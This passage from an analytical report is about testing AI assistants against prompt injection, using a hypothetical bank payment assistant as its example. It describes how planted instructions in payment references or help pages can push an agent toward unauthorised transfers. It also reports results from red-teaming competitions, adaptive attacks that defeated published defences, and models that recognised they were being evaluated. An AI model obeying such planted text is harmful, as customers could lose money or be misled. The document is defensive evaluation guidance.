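| NIST, AI 800-2 | Language models, through automated benchmarks | Enough for others to understand and reproduce the evaluation | Draft |

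For a bank worried about planted instructions, the OWASP AI Exchange is the most useful of these because it covers agents and their tools in detail. IMDA gives better advice on thresholds, but it wrote its guide for applications that generate text, such as chatbots and summarisers, and mostly leaves agents to future versions. It also describes its advice on indirect injection as a supplement to ordinary security testing.

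Official work on testing has often left out attacks. NAAIMES (2026), a document on good evaluation practice from a network of government AI institutes, excludes red teaming and the evaluation of agents from its scope. NIST plans to propose a general standard on AI testing to the formal standards bodies, but in August 2026 the proposal was still an outline. NIST (2025) does provide a common vocabulary of attacks, intended for use in later standards and guides.

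### Testing the model and testing the application

A supplier can measure how often its model follows instructions hidden in ordinary documents, but it can't know that a bank will connect the model to a payment system, or which filters will be between the two. The bank therefore has to test the complete application, including its tools and permissions.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation set up the pilot because most work on AI testing concerned models, and an application that connects a model to a company's own data and processes can fail in more places than the model alone.

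IMDA advises testing the whole application first, as a closed box, and then testing the parts inside it. Testing the parts can reveal faults that stay hidden when the whole application passes. For example, if the assistant resists every planted instruction, the bank could switch off the input filter and repeat the test. If the attacks now succeed, only the filter was stopping them, and an attacker who gets past it will meet little resistance.

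A system can also pass a test because the attack never reached the model. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to insert planted text by the route an attacker would use, and to confirm that it reaches the model before they judge the model's response. If the bank's software shortens long payment references, for example, the model may have received only part of the instruction. Shortening them does protect the system, but only weakly if other fields let longer text through.

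The most valuable advice in the OWASP guide may be to test the permission checks on tools without involving the model. Testers send requests directly to the component that authorises actions. If that component refuses a forbidden transfer, an attacker cannot get the transfer through by deceiving the model. The bank has no enforced protection if its only safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt forbidding such transfers.

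General-purpose test sets are a reasonable start. IMDA describes tests of CheckMate, a WhatsApp service in Singapore that uses an AI agent to check scams and dubious claims. Advai, a British testing company, began with public sets, including 300 samples from one on prompt injection and 100 prompts from another on indirect injection. It then added 386 prompts that people had written specifically for CheckMate's use. IMDA concludes that these tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service, but it gives no success rates for either kind of test, so it is hard to tell how much the tailored prompts added.

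*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes the same argument about a banking chatbot. Attacks unrelated to banking can give a misleading score, because nobody would try them against a bank.

### A test plan for the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank has adopted the program that blocks transfers to unconfirmed payees. The assistant can read transactions and the bank's help pages, answer questions and request transfers. The bank might draw up the following plan, with percentages given only as examples.

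| Asset | Entry point | Attacker's goal | Test category | Pass condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | Payment reference | Make the assistant send money to the attacker | Indirect injection, whole application | No such transfer in any attempt | Log of tool requests, account balances |
| Customers' money | Payment program, without the model | Get a forbidden transfer accepted | Tool permissions | Program refuses every payee not yet confirmed | Requests and refusals |
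| Customers' money | Confirmation screen | Persuade the customer to approve a false payee | Human oversight | Screen shows the true payee and none of the model's text | Recordings of the screen |
| Other customers' records | Chat window | Read someone else's transactions | Direct injection, confidentiality | No other customer's data in any attempt | Data requests and answers |
| Accurate answers | Payment reference | Give the customer false information | Indirect injection | At most 1% of attacked conversations | Conversations, number of successes |
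| Accurate answers | Help pages | Mislead many customers at once | Poisoning of retrieved data | At most 1% of attacked conversations | Page versions, answers |
| Normal service | Chat window | None | Ordinary requests | At least 98% completed correctly | Results and wrongly blocked requests |

The row on the confirmation screen matters because the payee rule makes the customer the attacker's target instead of the model. If a planted instruction makes the assistant tell the customer that a bill is overdue and must be paid at once, the customer may confirm the attacker as a new payee. The OWASP guide lists urgency, confusion and tiredness from repeated approvals among the ways an attacker can get past human oversight. The bank's own program should therefore produce the confirmation screen, with nothing on it that the model wrote.

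The last row prevents a cheap pass. An assistant that refuses every request will never pay an attacker, but nobody would use it.

Testers should first check that the safeguards work in normal use. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated a safeguard, such as a payee check, or the safeguard was already broken. They should then test short and long conversations separately, since an assistant that resists an attack in a single exchange may comply after many.

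The OWASP guide also tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. The bank cannot let them experiment with customers' money, so it needs a faithful copy of the assistant, with invented customers and no connection to the real payment network. Poor isolation contributed to the breaches during AI companies' own tests in the summer of 2026, so the bank should check the copy's isolation before testing starts.

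#### How many attempts are enough

Because a language model can answer the same input differently each time, testers have to repeat each attack. Suppose that an attack has probability *p* of succeeding on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a weakness can be exploited in 1% of attempts, the chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% at 299 attempts. Testers who make 299 attempts without success can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. With 30 attempts, they would miss such a weakness about three times in four.

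Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts would reveal such a failure only about 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. IMDA's estimate is therefore too low, which strengthens its broader point that brute force becomes impractical.

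The formula also understates the bank's risk, because a real attacker keeps using whatever works instead of picking attempts at random. A pass condition of "no transfer in any attempt" is therefore much weaker than it looks if it depends on the model's behaviour. The bank should rely mainly on the payment program, whose rule its engineers can inspect line by line, and use the attacks on the whole application to look for ways around that rule.

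#### The record of the test

The bank should keep the evidence listed in the table with the exact versions of the model, system prompt, filters and tools, so that people can tell later whether the result still applies. David C suggests that a live system's logs might include the model's full inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Testers need at least these records, because the assistant may write a harmless answer while requesting a harmful transfer.

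The record should also list what the testers did not try. The OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings. This is a good rule because readers will otherwise assume that anything the record doesn't mention is safe. If the testers had no time to examine the help pages, the person who approves the release should know.

prEN 18282's clause on documentation has headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. A provider that writes these up as it goes will have most of its file ready by the end of the test.

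### Deciding whether to deploy

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can change them to suit the results. An organisation may adjust a threshold later, for example after adding another safeguard, but it must have evidence for the change and document it. The OWASP AI Exchange leaves more to judgement after the test. Under its procedure, a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. A launch deadline can make a team too willing to judge harm acceptable, so the bank would do better to follow IMDA.

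When there is no obvious threshold, IMDA suggests comparing the application with its previous version, the underlying model, similar products or the people who did the job before. The bank might compare the assistant with its telephone staff, whom fraudsters also sometimes deceive. But a fraudster can try the assistant thousands of times for very little money, so the same failure rate could cause much larger losses.

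Some failures should block release whatever the overall score. IMDA calls such conditions "hard-gates". Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. Even a single failure involving harmful specialised advice, however, calls for investigation. The 95% default may be reasonable for a public information chatbot that most people use honestly. The bank could not accept it for transfers because it would allow one attack in twenty to succeed.

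Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, builds this idea into a scoring formula. The formula combines four scores out of 100, for the agent's behaviour in tests (E), the quality of the instructions and data around it (Q), compliance (C) and the organisation's control over it (G). With equal weights, the overall score is their geometric mean:

(E × Q × C × G)^¼

An agent that scores 90, 90, 90 and 20 has an ordinary average of 72.5 but a geometric mean of about 62, because a very low score pulls the geometric mean down further. A hurried manager might still accept 62, so the formula also caps the final score below the level needed for release if the agent has a critical failure, such as misuse of a tool. Missing evidence for any of the four scores also blocks release. Bousetouane works for the company behind the tool that calculates this score, which is a reason for caution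 about the index, but the bank can use the cap and the rule on missing evidence without it.

#### When a test fails

When a system fails a test, developers often start by rewriting the system prompt or adding a filter. IMDA warns that a new system prompt can fix one failure and cause others, so testers must rerun the full set of tests. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

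Removing permissions is more dependable. David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. If the assistant can pay anyone, the attacker could empty the account. If it can pay only confirmed payees, the attacker might cause a duplicate payment to the electricity company. An assistant that can only read transactions cannot move money, though it might still mislead the customer or reveal private information.

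Each reduction in permissions makes the product less useful, so a bank will be tempted to try another filter first. It could instead launch with few permissions and add more as tests support them. Either way, the testers need to examine the changed system, because they ran their earlier tests on the previous version.

#### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk will remain after the last test, and David C wants the people who own that risk, as well as the security team, to know about it. The best person to accept it on the bank's behalf is probably a senior manager at the bank who is responsible for payments and has the authority to stop the launch. The testers should not accept it, because their job is to report it. The software firm is also a poor choice, since the bank and its customers would bear most of the loss.

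Bousetouane's list of governance evidence is a fair guide to what that manager should ask for before signing. It includes a named owner, a defined scope, monitoring, an incident plan and a way to withdraw the agent. The manager should also see every threshold that changed after testing and the reason for each change.

#### When to test again

IMDA lists scheduled reviews, user feedback that reveals something the tests missed, and significant changes to the application as occasions for retesting. After a significant change, such as a new model, system prompt, feature or integration, the organisation should repeat the original tests. Srivastava and colleagues also treat red teaming as a recurring exercise, especially after a change to the system's structure. Organisations that follow EN 304 223 must re-run evaluations on a new model version.

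IMDA allows a scheduled review to use only some of the original tests. This is adequate for checking whether the assistant's answers have drifted, but not for checking security, because attackers develop methods that the old tests don't cover. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to reconsider their choice of attacks each time. The bank should follow this advice, and should also retest whenever the assistant gains a permission or begins to read text from a new source, even if the change looks small to its developers.

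#### Uses that may not suit a language model

If the bank finds that no version of the assistant is both useful enough to launch and safe enough to approve, a language model may be the wrong tool, as David C warns. The bank could still keep the assistant for questions about spending, where a wrong answer is annoying but usually harmless, and send customers who want to move money to the ordinary payment form.

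## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

In the example test plan for the bank's assistant, planted text may mislead the customer in at most 1% of attacked conversations. This limit is an attack success rate, the usual measure of resistance to prompt injection. The same assistant could score below 1% or above 50%, depending on what the testers count, how many attempts they make and whether they adapt their attacks to its defences.

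### What an attack success rate counts

The rate per attempt is the share of attacks that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. A scenario combines an ordinary task for the assistant, a place where an attacker can put text, and a harmful result the attacker wants.

Suppose the bank's testers make 100 attempts in each of 20 scenarios and succeed ten times, each time in a different scenario. The success rate is 0.5% per attempt and 50% per scenario. The bank should worry more about the 50%, because a thief who has found one payment reference that works can send it to every customer.

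The measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which people made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. They use the success rate for all attempts, 3.2%, rather than the rate for submitted attempts, 12.8%. Rates also vary from one session to the next, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend averaging over several runs.

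A low attack success rate means little without a measure of how useful the system still is. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found that defences which stopped known attacks often made the agent substantially worse at its ordinary work. One of these defences cut the success rate of known attacks to 0% on every model. Testers should therefore report how many ordinary tasks the system completes with and without an attack.

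False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose the bank receives a million payments a day and ten of them carry planted instructions. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless payments would raise about 10,000 alarms a day. Only about one in 1,100 would be real, and the staff would soon stop reading them.

For controls outside the model, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* also proposes counting how often the system asks a person for approval. Without this count, a low attack rate could hide the approval fatigue that OWASP warns about.

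### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for how many attempts testers need also works from the attacker's side. If *k* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little protection against an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

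For a test in which all *n* attacks failed, there is a quick approximation to the highest *p* that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

This upper bound is about 1% for 300 failures, in line with the earlier calculation, and about 0.1% for 3,000.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real results do not fit these assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that Anthropic model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

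| Attempts allowed | Measured success rate | What the formula predicts from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%. From that average, the formula predicts a 99% success rate after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because by then the attacker has broken all the weak scenarios and further attempts on the rest never work. Applying the formula to an average rate overstates the risk whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios.

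If an attacker learns from failures, the chance of success rises with each attempt, so the calculated rate will be too low instead. The bank can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so it should measure the success rate after 10 and 100 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate after one.

The 3/*n* bound can be badly wrong too, usually by understating the risk. If the 300 failed attempts are ten attacks repeated 30 times each, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten failures only give an upper bound of about 26%. Even 300 different attacks are not a random sample of the attacks criminals will devise next year.

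*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to resist injection, handles this problem honestly. Its researchers tested their defence with an automated adaptive attack, which failed because it never received a signal it could learn from. They did not count this in the defence's favour, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed resistance only to fixed attacks.

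### The US government's hijacking experiment

The experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST published in January 2025, had already shown a clear gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The testers targeted an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to known attacks. They used AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. While doing a legitimate task, the agent comes across data containing planted instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

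The strongest attack already in the framework worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random part of the office tasks, and measured them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The increase cannot come from tuning the attack to the test tasks, because the red teamers had not used those tasks to develop it. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system in advance.

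CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's tasks separately. Their average success rate was 57%, but that average gave a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as running a malicious program on the user's computer. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. (The formula would have predicted almost 100%.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% is not a sound basis for judging a current model. The rise from 11% is still instructive because only the attacks changed.

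### The public competitions

In March 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AISI offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make an AI agent break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario it faced.

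Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Both averages are higher than the 3.4% figure, apparently because the organisers divided successes by user sessions rather than by single attempts. The difference between indirect and direct injections is what matters for the bank, because a tester who types attacks only into the chat window would miss the more dangerous route.

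The organisers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attempt per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded in nearly all of them for most models. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks, and a beginner would do worse. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition, so such a collection remains partly useful against new models.

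The successor competition, analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, took place in late 2025 and covered only indirect injection. In most scenarios the attacker had to cause the harm and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer, which is usually all users read. The 464 participants attacked 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

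The rates per scenario are less reassuring than the rates per attempt. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%, even though it resisted 99.5% of attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The successful attacks were also far from independent. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A bank that tries ten variants of one template therefore learns about only one attack.

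Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So a test set of attacks that worked on weak models will overstate a strong model's resistance.

The paper describes its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. I would not treat this as a strict upper bound, though, because the participants were competing for a share of $40,000 over three weeks, and a gang trying to steal from a bank's customers could spend much more.

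CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from the same data that comparing models' resistance can help a company choose one, because resistance differed sharply between models and did not simply follow their general ability. The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026, as well as a public bug bounty for indirect injections against agent software in real use.

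### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Unlike the competitions, which tested models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences that developers add to models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with automated methods that adjusted to its responses, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

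| Type of defence | Example | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Near zero in most original papers | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | Near zero in most original papers | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

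The rates in different rows are not comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take to break. A defence that makes attacks take ten times as much computing power could still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful in this way, since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, although the detectors' false alarm rates were already higher than those of the other defences.

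People still did better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all of them. A company that relies only on automated tools may therefore overestimate its system's resistance to prompt injection.

The study is strong evidence against trusting a model, or a second model that monitors it, to recognise every attack. None of the 12 defences was an outside program that limits what an agent may do, such as the bank's rule on confirmed payees, so the study does not show that such limits fail.

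### What researchers have found since

Work published in 2026 mostly confirms the result for defences that depend on a model's judgement. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open model and found that some with low attack success rates against fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% against adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026), a shared platform for such tests, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on another, even before anyone adapts the attacks.

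Checks in ordinary code have worked better than defences that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

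That is an impressive result for a narrow task. The testers had placed the secrets in the system themselves, so the code could search for them directly. The bank could use a similar check to keep account numbers out of an answer, but no simple program can recognise every misleading statement about a customer's spending.

Both models and automated attackers have improved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model tested was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker could use the full budget. A figure for this model's resistance is therefore incomplete without the attacker's budget. The attacker also became more effective when it kept a record of strategies that had worked earlier.

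### What the developers' system cards report

Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it describes its models' tests and risks, have given the most detailed injection figures. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

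Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in July, resisted attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The Decoder's headline overstates these results. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The scenarios also cover only attacks that testers thought of, and real attackers may try others. The near-immunity was measured in Anthropic's own software, so a bank that connects Opus 5 to its own tools would have to measure the rate again.

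Anthropic has since released newer models, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The contents list of Mowshowitz's review of their system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a section on prompt injection in agents. The Opus 5 figures may not carry over to these models, which could be more or less resistant.

OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to turn into an attack success rate. It reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. That finding concerns users who ask for something harmful, but the victim of an indirect injection has made a harmless request. OpenAI also warns, in a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across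 settings, a caution that applies equally to injection tests.

The most useful recent figures for Google are the November results for Gemini 4 Argon, which come from an adaptive test in a research paper. Argon's 13% failure rate at 150 queries can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, because the attackers, the scenarios and the number of attempts were all different.

Even for a single model, the choice of test can change the figure more than a hundredfold. These are all results for Claude Opus 4.5:

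| Attack success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | All attempts in the late 2025 competition |
| 2.5% | Successful attacks on various models, rerun on Opus 4.5 |
| 4.7% | One strong attack in the Gray Swan benchmark |
| 35% | Competition scenarios with at least one success |
| 63% | The Gray Swan benchmark after 100 attempts |

A developer could honestly publish any of these. Cards also differ in whether the safeguards were on, whether the model could reason before acting, and whether an attack counted if the user could have noticed it. To compare two models, a buyer needs someone to run the same attacks on both, with the same budget and tools.

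### Setting a legal pass mark

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to set their metrics and thresholds before testing, and a regulator or standards body might one day want to set one threshold for all of them. If models had to resist at least 80% of attacks, Gemini 4 Argon would pass at 150 queries and fail at the full budget. A usable rule would therefore also have to state whether it counts attempts or scenarios, how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows about the defences, and how much ordinary work the system must still complete.

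A fixed list of attacks would also become outdated quickly. If a regulator had capped the success rate of AgentDojo's built-in attacks at 5%, Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign would both have passed, yet adaptive attackers beat both more than 95% of the time. Once a list is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or not, which improves their scores more than their security. The law could instead require new attacks for each test, without listing them.

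#### The case for standard benchmarks

Standard benchmarks still deserve a place in such a rule. They are cheap enough for a small software firm to run after every change, unlike tests by a team of skilled attackers. They also make results comparable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that its attacks were hard to compare with earlier ones because few researchers had published versions that others could run. On 80 shared scenarios, an existing public attack broke two and the paper's own attack broke six. Because the scenarios were the same, the tripled success rate could be attributed to the choice of attacker.

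A benchmark of fixed attacks is more informative when a system fails it than when it passes. *AutoDojo* rightly calls a low attack success rate on such a benchmark "cheaply earned", so a system that cannot achieve one is not ready for release. A regulator could therefore use a standard benchmark as a minimum and also require an adaptive test.

Benchmarks need maintenance. CAISI's staff spent several days correcting faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding more serious harms, then published the improved version. The competition organisers keep most of their successful attacks private and offer to run them on request. This slows developers' efforts to tune their models to the test, but outsiders have to trust the organisers' results.

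#### Low rates and powerful tools

No single threshold suits every system, because the damage depends on the tools the system can use. If criminals send 10,000 planted payment references and 0.5% of them work, the attack succeeds 50 times. That means 50 misleading summaries if the assistant can only summarise spending, but it could mean 50 emptied accounts if the assistant can pay anyone. CAISI makes the same point about stealing a user's files, which succeeded less often than other tasks but would do far more harm than an unwanted email.

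A regulator could deal with this by setting a separate limit for each action, as the bank's test plan does, with stricter limits for more harmful actions.

#### Limits on permissions

For the most harmful actions, it may be better to require a limit on what the system can do, such as the bank's rule on confirmed payees. Engineers can check the rule and confirm that no other route leads to the payment network, and their result will still hold when someone finds a new way to word an attack.

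Models also increasingly recognise tests of their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These were general audits, not injection tests, and nobody has established how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. But a regulator who relies on a measured rate has to assume that the model acts the same way with real customers, while a regulator who relies on a payment rule does not.

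Permission limits can fail too. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL and ROPE, two designs that track where information comes from, are immune to reworded attacks only if their developers specify the policies correctly. Known attacks still succeeded against CaMeL at single-digit rates, and it was among the defences that often made the agent less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* sets out a test in which the attacker knows the policy and may also try to persuade the user to approve a forbidden action. In June 2026 it was still unknown whether such controls would withstand a strong attacker of this kind.

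A legal test could therefore keep the division in the bank's test plan, allowing no forbidden transfers and measuring the rate of misleading answers. That rate should be based on a stated number of adaptive attempts.

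## Who may carry out the tests

The result of an injection test depends on how hard the testers try, so it matters who they are and what they stand to lose from a bad result. The people who built the bank's assistant can test it every day, but they also want to launch it. An outsider has less reason to be lenient, but may get only a few days and no access beyond a chat window. Most rules let the company choose the tester.

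### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | What it is best placed to find | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | Code, system prompt and logs, at any time | Known weaknesses, after every change | They judge their own work and want to release it |
| A separate internal team | Nearly the same, if managers insist on it | The developers' mistaken assumptions | It has the same employer, and the developers' managers may overrule it |
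| A hired outside tester | Whatever the contract allows, for a limited time | Attacks it has seen work on other clients | It wants the client to hire it again |
| An accredited assessor (notified body) | Documentation and test data, sometimes the model | Gaps between the evidence and the legal requirements | The provider pays it, but it can lose its designation |
| A government institute | Usually whatever the developer agrees to | Weaknesses that affect national security | It may depend on developers' goodwill |

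The bank can have its payment assistant tested by the software firm's developers, its own separate team or a hired tester. The AI Act does not require an accredited assessor for such a system, and government institutes concentrate on the most capable models. An internal team's independence depends on whom it reports to. If the bank's testers report to the manager who promised the launch date, they are little more independent than the developers.

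Government institutes can bring knowledge that private testers lack. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions that state evaluators can use national security expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they point out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. An institute in that position has to consider whether a company will respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. The EU's AI Office doesn't have this problem with general-purpose models, because it can demand access.

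Institutes can also recruit the public, as AISI did for its 2025 competition with Gray Swan.

### What testers are allowed to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. White-box access covers everything, including the model's internal calculations and the ability to retrain it.

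The access levels come from work on capability evaluations, but they are just as useful for security testing. When a planted instruction fails, a black-box tester learns only that it failed. Token probabilities might show that it almost worked and that a small change of wording is worth trying. White-box access can reveal still more, but a thief attacking the bank would not have it. Testers should therefore record which attacks they could find only with inside access.

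Testers also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In less than a week, a team can run tests it has already built but has little time to design new ones for the model. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, much more time and information to investigate four break-ins by Claude models during tests (Anthropic, 2026). METR has an initial eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information. An investigation is a bigger job than a routine test, but the agreement shows that a developer can give an outside evaluator this much time and access when it wants to.

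### What the rules require

Provision 5.2.5-2.1 of ETSI's EN 304 223 recommends but does not require that developers and system operators use independent security testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". The standard doesn't define "independent", so a separate team inside a bank could arguably qualify. A bank that wants its software firm to hire outsiders should write that into the contract.

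The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have relevant academic or professional expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

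How much access outside evaluators should get is open to argument. The institute's summary gives internal calculations and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They associate best practice with black-box access and minimal information, and suggest this might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. A developer who wanted to reveal as little as possible would prefer that reading. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluators are assessing, which is similarly open to dispute.

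#### Notified bodies and Annex XIV

A notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority, assesses the few high-risk systems that need an outside conformity assessment. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, it must be independent of the provider and must not have helped to design the system. It works mainly from the provider's documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, Annex VII requires it to carry out adequate tests itself, and it can examine the model when other ways of checking have failed.

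In July 2026 the European Union added Annex XIV, which limits each notified body to the types of system for which an authority has designated it. Bodies use these codes when they apply:

| Codes | Types of AI system |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in regulated products, with one code for each product law |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
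| AIH 0101 | Rule-based and expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, audio and other signals, text or images, and systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

Separate codes for generative and agentic AI are sensible, because an assessor who knows face recognition well may never have tested a model by planting instructions in its input. But the codes classify systems rather than testing methods, so a designation for agentic AI would not in itself prove that a body's staff can run an adaptive attack.

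Under certain conditions, bodies already notified under product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's duties for such products begin. A body that wants to continue after that will need a designation under the AI Act itself. To speed up designation, the amendments allow a single application and assessment where the product law already provides for one.

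### Two kinds of expertise

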